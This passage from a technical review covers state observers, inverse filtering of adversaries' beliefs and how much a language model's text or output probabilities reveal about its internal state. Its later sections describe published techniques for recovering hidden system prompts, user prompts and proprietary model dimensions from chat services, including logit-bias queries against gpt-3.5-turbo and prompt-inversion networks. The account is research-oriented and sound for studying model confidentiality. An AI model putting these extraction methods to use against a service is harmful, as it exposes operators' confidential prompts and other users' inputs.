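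This works if two different states always produce different readings within an arbitrarily short time, whatever the input, and if the plant without input is differentially observable. Woelk and colleagues train two networks together, one for ω and one for the inverse of T, on recorded inputs, readings and true states. They prove that the gap between the training error and the expected error on new data shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, apart from a small error due to the time step. The new data must have the same distribution of starting states and inputs as the training data.

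They test the method on two simulated reactors. For the bioreactor, the observer estimates the concentrations of a microorganism and its nutrient from measurements of the microorganism's concentration alone. They simulated 300 runs of 100 seconds for this reactor. For the Williams-Otto reactor, two of six concentrations are measured and the filter has 14 states. A single decoder for all six concentrations did not converge in training, so they used a separate decoder for each. The table gives the errors on test runs, combined over all states, with and without random disturbances in the inflow. Errors can be compared only within a column.

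| Observer | Bioreactor | Bioreactor, disturbed | Williams-Otto | Williams-Otto, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KKL observer from the exact equations | 0.0157 | 0.0205 | – | – |
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.0262 | 0.0302 | 0.156 | 0.158 |
| Sliding-mode observer | 0.0284 | 0.0161 | 0.0541 | 0.0392 |
| Learned observer | 0.0233 | 0.0274 | 0.0394 | 0.0630 |

The learned observer outperforms both the Kalman filter and the sliding-mode observer on undisturbed runs, even though only the other two are given the exact equations. With disturbances, the sliding-mode observer is better on both reactors. The learned observer's large lead over the Kalman filter on the Williams-Otto reactor is probably weak evidence for the benefit of learning, because Woelk and colleagues set the filter's tuning matrices to the identity, and the output matrix they print adds the two measured concentrations into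 a single signal, which loses information.

They also assume that two copies of the plant given the same input converge to the same state, wherever they start. Someone who knew the equations of such a plant could estimate its state by simulating it with the same input. The tests therefore don't show how well the method works on plants whose starting state has a lasting effect.

### Training on equations instead of recorded states

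If the equations are known but no recordings of the state exist, the equations can take the place of the recordings in training. Farkane, Boutayeb and colleagues (2025), in *PINN-Obs*, use a physics-informed neural network, meaning one whose training objective penalises violations of known equations. Their network takes the time t as its input and returns an estimate x̂(t) and an observer gain L(t). The objective adds three errors: the mismatch with the chosen starting estimate, the amount by which x̂ violates the observer equation

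dx̂/dt = F(x̂) + L(t)(s − ŝ),

to which they add a term for any known input, and the mismatch between predicted and measured readings. If the last two errors are zero over some window, x̂ is a motion of the known equations that reproduces the readings. For an observable plant, it must then be the true one. Their simulated examples include a motor with five states and a satellite.

F appears in the objective, although they call the method model-free. The gain depends only on time, so in a new run that starts from a different state, the observer repeats the same sequence of gains even if the plant passes through its states in a different order. *Designing Robust Software Sensors for Nonlinear Systems via Neural Networks and Adaptive Sliding Mode Control* (2025), by the same group, makes the gain depend on the current input and reading as well.

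### When the observed system is a controller

Training a decoder for a controller requires recorded values of the controller's hidden state z. Someone with the network's weights can generate as many as they like by running the network on simulated readings. But if the network contracts, a plain copy of it is simpler and more accurate than a learned observer. Learned observers are more useful for networks such as the one-bit example, where a copy may keep its starting error forever.

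Someone without the controller's weights needs recordings of its hidden state to train a decoder, either logged by the operator or taken from a simulator that contains the same network. A model fitted only to sensor readings and actions learns its own internal state, which need not match the controller's. A decoder trained on the recordings estimates the controller's state, but only for that set of weights, because retraining the controller may change what every unit stores.

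The other difficulty is that the readings are now an input that keeps changing. Consider the controller dz/dt = −z + s with a = z, and a filter that receives only the actions, dw/dt = −2w + a. If the reading s has been 1 for a long time, then z = 1 and w = 0.5. If a sudden pulse has just raised z from 0 to 1, then w is still about 0. The hidden state z = 1 can therefore occur with two different values of w, so no map T from z to w exists. The extra term of Woelk and colleagues solves this. The filter becomes dw/dt = −2w + a + s, and the difference w − z decays as e^(−2t) for any readings.

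Their form requires the reading to enter the controller's equations linearly and the action to depend on z alone. In a typical recurrent network, the reading is inside the activation function, so it does not enter linearly. One workaround is to treat the reading as an additional known state and its rate of change as the input, which does enter linearly, but the outsider then has to estimate the derivative of the readings. States must also still be distinguishable under every input. The network with two stored bits fails this condition because some of its states produce the same actions forever if the readings stay at zero.

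One can also treat plant and controller as one system with state (x, z) and visible signals s and a. If nothing outside acts on the loop, it runs by itself, as the theorems of Andrieu and colleagues assume. But the theorems then require the plant's hidden state to be observable too, even if only the controller's state is of interest, and the map changes when the controller is attached to a different plant. For setpoint changes and disturbances, Andrieu and colleagues mention the usual approach of treating them as generated by another autonomous system. This may increase the number of derivatives needed. If ℓ rises from 3 to 5 with two visible signals, the filter needs 12 numbers instead of 8, and at κ = 10 the factor κ^ℓ that governs the noise grows from 1,000 to 100,000.

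In practice, one can train a recurrent network on the recorded states with both readings and actions as inputs, much as the robot's network receives both measurements and commands. A contracting network is then a poor choice for a controller with a long memory, such as the one from the previous section whose actions don't reveal its stored sign while the readings are zero. If a contracting observer shrinks any trace of the sign in its state to 58 per cent at each step, the trace shrinks by a factor of more than 10²³ in a hundred steps. An observer that keeps the sign for longer also takes longer to lose its starting errors.

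## An agent that acts on its own estimate of the world

Someone who has neither a controller's equations nor recordings of its hidden state may still know what the controller is for. If it has to track or steer a system (the plant) that it measures imprecisely, they can assume that it does this well and use that assumption in place of the missing equations. The controller would then combine its noisy readings into the best available estimate of the plant's state and choose its actions from that estimate. The hidden state z is then the estimate or, more generally, the belief, meaning a probability distribution over the plant's possible states.

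Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy (2019), in *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?*, study this problem for a drone that a radar is tracking. The radar adjusts its beam based on its estimate z of the drone's position x. The drone's operator knows x and sees the adjustments a with some noise, but doesn't see the radar's measurements s. The operator wants to find z. Working out another system's estimates in this way is called inverse filtering.

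### A Kalman filter for a Kalman filter's estimate

Let the drone move at random along a line, with

x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k),  s(k) = x(k) + v(k),

where w has variance 0.5 and the radar's noise v has variance 1. The best estimator for this problem is a Kalman filter, which settles into the rule

z(k+1) = z(k) + K(s(k+1) − z(k)).

The gain K satisfies K²/(1 − K) = 0.5/1, the ratio of the two variances, so K = 0.5. An operator who knows the variances and assumes the radar filters optimally can therefore derive the radar's equation without looking inside the radar.

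The operator doesn't know s(k+1) but can replace it with x(k+1) + v(k+1). Let the observed action be the estimate plus noise ε of variance 0.25. Then

z(k+1) = 0.5z(k) + 0.5x(k+1) + 0.5v(k+1),  a(k) = z(k) + ε(k).

For the operator, this is an ordinary linear system with hidden state z and known input x. Its process noise is 0.5v, with variance 0.25. The operator can run a second Kalman filter on it. With p for the variance of the operator's error, each step first predicts

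ẑ⁻ = 0.5ẑ(k) + 0.5x(k+1),  p⁻ = 0.25p(k) + 0.25,

and then corrects the prediction with the new action:

L = p⁻/(p⁻ + 0.25),  ẑ(k+1) = ẑ⁻ + L(a(k+1) − ẑ⁻),  p(k+1) = (1 − L)p⁻.

In the following run, the radar's estimate starts at zero, and the operator knows this. The operator sees only the columns for x and a.

| Step | Position x | Reading s | Radar's estimate z | Action a | Operator's estimate ẑ |
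|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.70 | 1.59 |

At step 4 the drone has moved back to 1, but the radar still places it at 1.88. The operator's estimate of 1.59 shows that the radar's value is too high.

The operator's error settles at a standard deviation of about 0.36, compared with 0.58 for an operator who ignores the actions. It never goes to zero, because each unseen reading adds new noise to z. The attacker with the joint Kalman filter saw the readings and so avoided this noise.

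The outcome depends on the assumed gain. Suppose the radar really uses K = 0.2, perhaps because it overestimates its own noise, and the drone moves steadily by 1 per step. The radar's estimate then lags the drone by 4, but an operator who assumes K = 0.5 infers a lag of about 3.1. In this case the operator can tell that something is wrong, because the actions differ from the operator's predictions by about −2 at every step, when the differences should average zero with a standard deviation of 0.73.

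Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy also show how to estimate the accuracy of the radar's sensor from the radar's actions, by choosing the value that makes the recorded actions most likely. They assume that the radar has an accurate model of the drone's random motion and doesn't detect the probing. A radar that detected it could choose actions that mislead the operator.

### Nonlinear filters

In a linear problem, the operator can compute the radar's gains in advance, but the gain of an extended Kalman filter depends on the radar's current estimate, which the operator is trying to find. The inverse filter in *Inverse Extended Kalman Filter* (Singh, Chattopadhyay and Mishra, 2022) therefore evaluates the gain at the operator's estimate of the radar's estimate. Singh's doctoral thesis, *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial Systems* (2025), proves that this inverse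 filter is stable under mild conditions if the radar's filter is stable.

*Inverse Particle Filter* (2024) extends the approach to general probability distributions, but its basic version requires the operator to know which filter the radar uses. Singh's simulations suggest that a wrong guess often does little harm, but several of the mismatches she tests are between related filters, such as an ordinary extended Kalman filter and a second-order one, which both approximate the same optimal calculation. A learned controller may depart from that calculation in other ways, so the simulations are only limited evidence that a wrong guess about such a controller would do little harm.

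### Beliefs over a few possible states

If the plant has a finite number of states, the belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state. *What Did Your Adversary Believe?* (Mattila, Lourenço and colleagues, 2019) simulates an agent that tracks a plant with three states, using a sensor with three possible readings. The agent takes one action if it assigns state 1 a probability of at least 0.5, and another otherwise.

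Suppose this agent begins with equal probabilities. Using the paper's transition and sensor probabilities, it then assigns state 1 a probability of 0.56, 0.19 or 0.32, depending on which of the three readings it receives. If the agent takes the first action, the outsider knows that this probability is 0.56. If it takes the second, the probability could be 0.19 or 0.32, and the outsider can use the true state to judge which is more likely. In state 2, the sensor gives the reading that leads to 0.19 with probability 0.8 and the one that leads to 0.32 with probability 0.1, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of 0.19. In state 1, the odds in favour of 0.19 are only 3 to 4.

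Each new reading triples the number of possible beliefs, which gives 59,049 after ten steps. Particle filters avoid this growth by keeping a limited random sample of the possibilities. Mattila and Lourenço's paper also uses later actions to revise earlier estimates, since a belief that seemed plausible at step 3 may not lead to the agent's action at step 6. In 1,000 simulated runs, this reduced the average error.

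The outsider can learn much more if the agent reveals its beliefs directly. *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (Mattila, Rojas and colleagues, 2020) shows how to recover the agent's assumed transition probabilities, its assumed sensor probabilities and all its readings from a sequence of beliefs. For a plant with n states, n + 1 suitably varied beliefs for each possible reading, together with the updates that follow them, are enough to determine the probabilities. The method works even if the agent's assumptions are wrong, because it recovers the ones the agent used. Someone who also knows the true states can then find the sensor's actual accuracy by counting how often each reading occurs in each state.

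### Fitting the agent's assumptions

Researchers can usually observe only the actions of an animal or trained network, and those actions may rest on false assumptions about its surroundings. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) models a foraging animal as an agent that acts optimally under its own, possibly false, assumptions about the world. The method estimates both these assumptions and what the agent finds rewarding. Two older methods estimate one and take the other as known. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the rewards, and inverse optimal control estimates the assumptions.

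*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines a problem in which the outsider has a record of the plant's states and the agent's actions but not of the agent's beliefs. The outsider first writes down a family of possible agents, which differ in parameters such as how noisy they assume their sensor is or how much effort reduces their reward. For each setting of these parameters, the outsider works out the optimal policy and the probability that an agent with this policy would have produced the recorded actions. The best-fitting setting gives the agent's assumptions and rewards, and inverse filtering with that setting gives the agent's belief at each moment.

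Solving a new control problem for every candidate is slow, so a 2020 paper of the same title first trains optimal controllers across the whole range of parameters, then searches for the values that best explain the behaviour. The method recovered the known parameters of a simulated agent. This check is necessary, but the simulated agent had the kind of internal model the method is designed to recover. The paper leaves behaviour recorded from living subjects to later work. An animal would have no known parameters to compare with, so a good fit to its actions would be weaker evidence about its beliefs.

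### The co-state account of memory

An agent may not need to store its whole belief. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that the hidden state of a recurrent controller acts as the co-state, a quantity from optimal control theory. Let V(x) be the lowest total future cost achievable from plant state x. Along an optimal path, the co-state λ is the gradient of V, so it measures how much a small change in the plant's state would raise or lower that cost.

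For example, suppose a controller moves a plant with dx/dt = a, and cost accumulates at the rate ½(4x² + a²). The lowest future cost is then V(x) = x², and the co-state is λ = 2x. At x = 3, λ is 6, and moving the plant to 3.1 raises the future cost by 0.61, from 9 to 9.61. According to Pontryagin's minimum principle, the best action minimises ½a² + λa, the part of the present and future cost that depends on the action. This gives a = −λ = −6, so the controller needs x only to determine λ.

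The co-state also follows an equation of its own, here dλ/dt = −4x. In general, it has the form

dλ/dt = −(gradient of the state cost) − (matrix) λ,

in which λ appears only linearly, even if the plant is nonlinear. Several modern recurrent networks update their memory in the same way, with a new value that depends linearly on the old one for given readings and actions. Leeftink and colleagues prove that such a network can carry the co-state exactly, as z = Tλ for a fixed matrix T, if it has the right weights and starting value and sees the plant's full state. GRUs and LSTMs lack this form because their gates depend on the memory itself.

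The proof shows what a network could store, but training may produce something else. The proof also assumes that the network sees the full state. This matters because updating λ requires information about x, which must come from the memory if the readings don't supply it. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the same numbers can both store λ and supply the information about x. The hidden state is then z = Px̂, where x̂ is the Kalman filter's estimate and P is the matrix of the quadratic future cost. If P is invertible, z is x̂ in different coordinates. The close match that Zhang and colleagues found between network memories and the states of a linear plant is therefore compatible with both accounts.

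To tell them apart, Leeftink and colleagues used a nonlinear plant, the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified model of a nerve cell. The controller had to bring the system to rest while observing only its voltage. They computed 500 optimal trajectories with their co-states and separately trained ten recurrent networks of each type, each with a hidden state of 64 numbers. They then fitted a linear map from hidden state to co-state on 80 per cent of the trajectories and tested it on the rest.

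A linear map from the plant's true state explains 87.0 per cent of the variation in the co-state, so a network that stored a perfect estimate of that state would already do well on this test. The table shows whether the memory exceeds this ceiling. R² is the share of the variation that the map from the hidden state explains, and the margins use ceilings recomputed for the states each network visited.

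| Network | R², ordinary training | Margin | R², with co-state loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

With ordinary training, which rewards only good control, S6 was the only network more than two standard deviations above the ceiling, and the LSTM was far below it. The last four networks in the table have the linear form that the theory describes, so that form was not enough to exceed the ceiling by that margin. The plant's state was easier to read from the memories than the co-state, with R² between 0.81 and 0.96 for the plant's state.

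The right-hand columns come from networks trained with an extra objective, the co-state loss. A second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward, and the loss penalises the controller when a learned linear map of its hidden state differs from the gradient of the critic's prediction. Training with this loss raised every type except the LRU clearly above the ceiling, and the two types outside the theory's class, the GRU and LSTM, gained most. The loss also improved walking in two simulated humanoid robots, which makes it a useful training method. But these networks carry the co-state because the researchers trained them to, so neither result is evidence about what networks store without the loss.

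Even the result for S6 has another possible explanation, because the ceiling applies only to linear maps from the plant's state. A network with 64 hidden numbers may also store nonlinear functions of its estimate, such as squares or products, and a linear combination of these could match the co-state better than the estimate alone. For an ordinarily trained network, the evidence therefore somewhat favors interpreting the memory as an estimate of the plant's state rather than as a co-state.

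### Different beliefs and goals behind the same actions

Inverse filtering infers an agent's beliefs from its actions, but different beliefs can lead to the same action. In the three-state example, every belief that gives state 1 a probability below 0.5 produces the second action. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) describes the same difficulty for agents that have to guess each other's goals. If an agent would act the same way whatever it believed about another agent's goal, the fitting procedure can't infer that belief from its actions.

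When the agent's goal is also unknown, a mistake about the goal can hide a mistake about the agent's estimate of the world, and vice versa. Suppose a heating controller sets its power in proportion to the difference between its target and its estimate of the room temperature. The room is at 19 degrees and the power is 3. The controller's estimate may be accurate and its target 22, or its sensor may read two degrees low, so that its estimate is 17 and its target is 20. The two controllers would always act the same unless someone repaired the faulty sensor, after which that room would settle at 20 instead of 22.

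*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula for inferring goals and beliefs jointly. It multiplies the prior probability of each combination of goals and beliefs by the probability of the observed actions under that combination, and it allows for agents that sometimes choose badly. The observed actions are always equally probable under the two heating controllers, so the odds between them stay at the outsider's prior odds, however long the record is.

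A constant error in a sensor is a rather special case, but the problem also arises with agents whose estimates are right on average. Let a plant follow x(k+1) = x(k) + a(k) + w(k), and let the agent pay x² + ra² per step, where r is the cost of effort. The optimal agent runs a Kalman filter with gain K and applies a = −Gz, where G is smaller when effort is more costly. Combining the two rules gives

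a(k+1) = (1 − K)(1 − G)a(k) − KG s(k+1).

Swapping K and G leaves this equation unchanged. One agent could have K = 0.8 and G = 0.2, so it trusts its sensor but acts gently because effort is expensive (r = 20). Another could have K = 0.2 and G = 0.8, so it distrusts its sensor but acts forcefully because effort is cheap (r ≈ 0.31). Both follow

a(k+1) = 0.16a(k) − 0.16s(k+1),

and once their actions agree, they agree forever. But when the action is −0.4, the gentle agent estimates that the plant is at 2, and the forceful agent estimates that it is at 0.5.

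An outsider can choose between them by assuming that the agent knows the true noise levels. If disturbances to the plant have 3.2 times the variance of the sensor noise, the optimal filter gain is 0.8, so the outsider concludes that the agent is the gentle one. This assumption can fail for a learned controller. If training produced the forceful agent, which treats its sensor as noisier than it is, the outsider infers an estimate four times too large and an effort cost more than sixty times too high. Unlike the radar with the wrong gain, this controller gives no sign that the assumption has failed, because the inferred model predicts every action as well as the true one would.

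Inverse rational control drops the requirement that the agent's assumptions be true, which increases the ambiguity. If the agent may also be mistaken about how strongly its actions move the plant, any K between 0 and 0.84 fits the rule above, each with its own effort cost and estimates. The same holds for every rule a(k+1) = da(k) − ms(k+1) with d between 0 and 1 and m positive, so each of these rules is optimal for some set of assumptions and costs, even if a network learned it badly or by accident. Kalman asked in 1964 which costs make a given control rule optimal. In this family, an answer always exists, so finding one is not evidence that the controller was optimising anything.

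More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two agents, but a change in circumstances might. If effort no longer carried a penalty and both agents worked out their best actions again, each would set G = 1 and cancel its whole estimate at every step. A reading of 1 would then produce an action of −0.8 from the gentle agent and −0.2 from the forceful one. A network with fixed weights, however, would keep following the same rule, so its behaviour would still fit both descriptions equally well.

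## A language model seen only through its text

A language model is a controller whose inputs and outputs are both text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces them one at a time. To choose each token, its neural network computes many numbers, called activations, that the user never sees. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) ask whether the text is enough to determine what happens inside the model. The "feelings" in the title are internal trajectories that the text does not reveal. The term is partly a joke, and the researchers do not claim that the models are sentient.

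### The window as the state

In their description, the state z is a window that holds the last c tokens. The network N turns the window into activations h, and a rule π picks the next token from them:

h(k) = N(z(k)),  a(k) = π(h(k)).

The window then drops its oldest token and adds the new one at the end. The user's text enters the window too.

This controller's memory is therefore visible text. If the window holds four words and the model has just written "rain is likely today", the window contains exactly those words, whatever the prompt was. Liu and colleagues prove that the last k tokens of the window are known after k steps, and the whole window after c steps, where c is its length. Someone who has read the conversation from the start knows the window's contents throughout. The old state eventually leaves the window completely, whereas in a recurrent network an error in the starting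 state might fade slowly or never.

The proof works for any N, so the reader can reconstruct the window without knowing anything about the network. Someone who has the weights can also compute every activation by running the network on the text. Without the weights, the window isn't enough to determine the activations, because two different models could produce the same sentence with entirely different activations. When Liu and colleagues call ordinary language models observable, they take N as given.

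Chat services usually draw the next token at random from the model's probabilities. This randomness does not affect the reconstruction, because the chosen token appears in the text. Someone who runs a copy of the model has to feed it the recorded tokens, since a copy that sampled its own would soon produce a different text.

### A hidden prompt

Operators of chat services often place instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Liu and colleagues model this as an extra position at the front of the window. The user can't see this position, and new tokens never push its content out, so waiting never makes the whole window visible.

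Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one hidden prompt and 0.6 under another, and always outputs the most probable token. It writes "yes" in both cases. If the later tokens also match, the two prompts produce the same text with different activations. Liu and colleagues call the set of all activation trajectories that fit a given text the indistinguishable set. The text determines the activation trajectory only if this set has one member.

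They measured these sets in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, using sentences from a dataset of film reviews as user prompts. They varied the hidden part, generated up to 100 tokens by taking the most probable one at each step, and counted how many variants produced the same text. The table gives the largest indistinguishable set as a share of all trajectories tested.

| Hidden part | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
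| One fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| One fixed vector that is not a token | 70% | 15% |
| One-step memory with an unknown setting | about 80% | about 30% |

In the first test, the hidden token was one of 100, and in an unlucky case a reader of GPT-2's output would still have 35 candidates after 100 steps. Each vector in the second test was the average of the vectors for ten random tokens. In the third, the hidden position stored a mixture of the m most probable tokens from the previous step. The reader knew the initial state of this memory but not m, which was between 1 and 20. A version with a longer memory was not observable either.

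These are early results on small models, and a single hidden token is far simpler than a real system prompt. Two models are too few to tell whether larger ones are easier to observe. Some of the differences that did not show in the text were probably trivial. In one GPT-2 example, every m from 3 to 19 produced the same sentence, perhaps because the less probable tokens hardly changed the mixture.

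### Questions that separate hidden prompts

What the user writes also affects how much the text reveals, just as the readings did for the network that stored two bits. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to find the user prompt that made GPT-2's next-token probabilities differ most between hidden prompts. In a test with 1,000 possible hidden tokens, this reduced the largest indistinguishable set to about ten tokens, or 1 per cent of the total. They leave open whether a better prompt could reduce it to one. The optimised prompt is a vector that goes directly into the network, and finding it required access to the weights, so the user of a chat service could neither find it nor type it in.

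An ordinary user can ask several questions instead. If each answer independently left 35 per cent of the candidate prompts, five answers would leave about half a per cent. Real answers are not independent, because hidden prompts with similar effects tend to fit the same answers. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who sees a single output and tries to infer another user's prompt from one who sends many queries to a web service and infers its system prompt from the answers.

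Random sampling can also help the user tell the two hidden prompts apart. If the model samples its tokens, asking the question from the earlier example 20 times produces about 18 "yes" answers under one prompt and about 12 under the other. Liu and colleagues studied only the rule of always choosing the most probable token and left other rules to future work.

If the weights are public, the outsider can test each candidate prompt on a copy of the model. Qwen and DeepSeek, for example, publish weights and also run web services. But ten hidden tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁷ prompts, too many to test. *PTP* (2026) avoids this search by training a second model to generate text backwards, from the response to the prompt. It accepts any prompt that produces the observed response, so the result can be any member of the indistinguishable set.

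### Why a high-gain observer does not help

A high-gain observer estimates derivatives of the controller's action, so it needs the action to be smooth. Text is a sequence of discrete tokens, so it has no derivatives to estimate. The difference between a token and the observer's prediction also means little, because token numbers are only labels, and token 500 is not halfway between tokens 499 and 501 in any useful sense.

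The other obstacle is that many activations lead to the same token. Suppose h is a single number, and the model gives three tokens the scores h, 0.5h and 0. For every positive h, the first token has the highest score. If the true value is 2 and the observer's estimate is 1, the observer still predicts the right token, so its correction is zero whatever the gain.

Hermann and Krener's gradient test fails for the same reason, since a small change in h usually leaves the chosen token unchanged. Liu and colleagues point out that such tests assume a smoothness that language models lack, and that discrete states require searching through the possibilities. Later tokens can still distinguish states that the first token does not, as later actions can in any discrete-time controller.

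### What output probabilities reveal

Some services give users the probabilities of tokens as well as the text, and these contain much more information about the activations. The scores in the example are called logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

For h = 2, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The natural logarithm of 0.665/0.090 is 2, the difference between the first and third logits. An outsider who knows how the model computes its logits can therefore recover h exactly.

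In a real model, h is a vector of D numbers from the last layer, and the logits are ℓ = Wh, where the matrix W has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. With wᵢ for the ith row,

log(pᵢ/p_V) = (wᵢ − w_V)·h.

D such ratios give D linear equations for h, which anyone who knows W can solve. Without W, the ratios still give h multiplied by an unknown matrix, which is h in other coordinates if that matrix is invertible. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) found that some choices of tokens give nearly redundant equations, and that D + 100 random tokens gave better results than the first D.

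Services rarely return all V probabilities, but some let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A bias of 3 on the third token in the example changes its probability to 0.665 and the first token's to 0.245. The ratio of third to first is then 2.72, and dividing it by e³ gives 0.135, the ratio without the bias. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used this method on gpt-3.5-turbo, a closed OpenAI model with about 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

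The researchers collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities. Every logit vector is W times a vector of D numbers, so the outputs can vary in only D independent directions. The measured number of directions levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that D is 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and measurement errors add directions.

These directions depend only on W, which helps an outsider notice changes. If the answers to a fixed test prompt change but the directions do not, the operator has either changed a hidden prompt or retrained other parts of the model, though the outsider cannot tell which from this test alone. Removing the option to bias logits would block the method, but Finlayson and colleagues note that the option has legitimate uses, such as suppressing unwanted words.

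### From probabilities to the prompt

An outsider who has recovered h may want to know the hidden prompt that produced it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in transformers, the dominant type of language model, different texts lead to different activations. The result holds with probability one for randomly initialised weights and still holds after training. They found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models. Liu and colleagues had assumed that many texts lead to the same activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to output probabilities, so these also determine the prompt in principle. However, the mathematics assumes exact numbers, while computers use rounded ones.

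Finding the prompt is easier for someone who has the weights and the activations at every position in the text. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. That person can therefore try every token in the first position, keep the one that gives the right activations, and move on to the second. Recovering ten tokens this way takes at most 500,000 trials, instead of 10⁴⁷. An outsider who has only the output probabilities cannot check the prompt one token at a time, because they lack the activations at the hidden positions.

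Nazir and colleagues instead train a network to guess the prompt from a series of recovered vectors, one for each token that the model generates. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the network recovered 24 per cent of hidden user prompts exactly from one generation step and 51 per cent from 64 steps. The best earlier method recovered 23 per cent. More steps help because some words in the prompt affect the probabilities only later in the response. On programming requests, which were not in the training data, the network recovered 60 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the best earlier method. It recovered only 13 per cent of a set of conversational prompts.

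System prompts were much harder to recover. On a scale where 100 means the guess has exactly the right tokens, the network scored 89 on ordinary prompts but 34 and 38 on two collections of system prompts. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised these scores to 44 and 51. Nazir and colleagues suggest that chat models are harder to invert here because their training discourages them from revealing system prompts.

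### A smaller state that predicts the same text

Someone who only wants to predict the model's text may not need its activations or its prompt. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study how small a state could be and still give the right probabilities. They arrange logits in a large matrix, with a row for each possible text so far and columns for the possible continuations. They prove that the rank of this matrix is at most d for every length of past text if and only if a model of the following form gives the same probabilities with a state of d numbers:

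a(k) is a random draw from softmax(Bz(k−1)),  z(k) = A z(k−1).

B may change from step to step, and A may depend on both the step and the token just drawn. For a given token, the update is linear. The equivalence resembles the result for linear controllers, where the rank of a similar matrix gives the size of the minimal state. Golowich and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns such a model from its logits, and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on the equivalence.

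Real language models have this structure only approximately. In the matrices that Golowich and colleagues computed, the ith singular value, which measures the strength of the ith independent direction, falls roughly as i^(−α). If α is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough to approximate the matrix to any given relative accuracy, however large the matrix is. For OLMo-7b, an openly published model, α is about 0.536. For an untrained model from the same family, it is 0.374.

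However, the trained model's exponent is only just above the limit. The squared error of the best rank-r approximation falls as r^(1−2α), so halving it for an infinite matrix would take about 15,000 times the rank. A small state may predict the model's probabilities fairly well, but these measurements don't suggest that it could match them closely for all texts.

### Mamba's running memory

Mamba, a language model based on the state-space equations of control theory, keeps a running memory instead of a window of past tokens. In each layer, the memory follows

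z(k) = A z(k−1) + B s(k),

where s is the layer's input and the matrices depend on the current token. Someone with the weights and the whole text can still compute this memory by running a copy. A reader who missed the beginning cannot wait for the old tokens to leave a window, and has to rely on their effect fading. The later tokens control how fast this happens. In a memory with one number and A = e^(−Δ), a token that sets Δ to 0.01 preserves 99 per cent of the old content, while one that sets it to 2 preserves 14 per cent.

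*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) measures how strongly each token influences Mamba's later memory and outputs. The score combines the token's effect on the memory, how long that effect persists, and how much of it reaches the output. In three models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, recent tokens had much more influence than old ones. This suggests that missing the beginning of the text often matters little, although the paper didn't test copies of the model with wrong starting states. The calculation uses the weights and internal activations, and its outputs are numbers inside the model, so it doesn't show how much of the memory a reader could recover from the text.

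### Hidden reasoning and private memory

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may see only the answer. While the model is working, this hidden reasoning is part of its context window, so the user does not know its state. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning after each turn. The next turn then starts from the visible conversation and any system prompt.

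One consequence is that such a model cannot reliably keep a secret it has made up. In Hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the visible pattern is "_ a _ e", so the word could be "cake" or "game", and the user guesses M. The correct answer is no for "cake" and yes for "game". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so a model that sees nothing else is equally likely to say yes whichever word it chose earlier.

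Baldelli and colleagues turn this argument into a proof that no such model can guarantee consistent answers while the conversation does not determine the secret. The proof assumes that the model could have chosen either word, because a program that always chose "cake" would need no memory between turns.

They tested four models in 50 games each. After four turns, they continued each conversation in several copies. In one they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the pattern. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed, rejected the alternatives and had not given the word away earlier. The table shows the percentage of games passed.

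| Model | Conversation only | All reasoning kept | Short private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |

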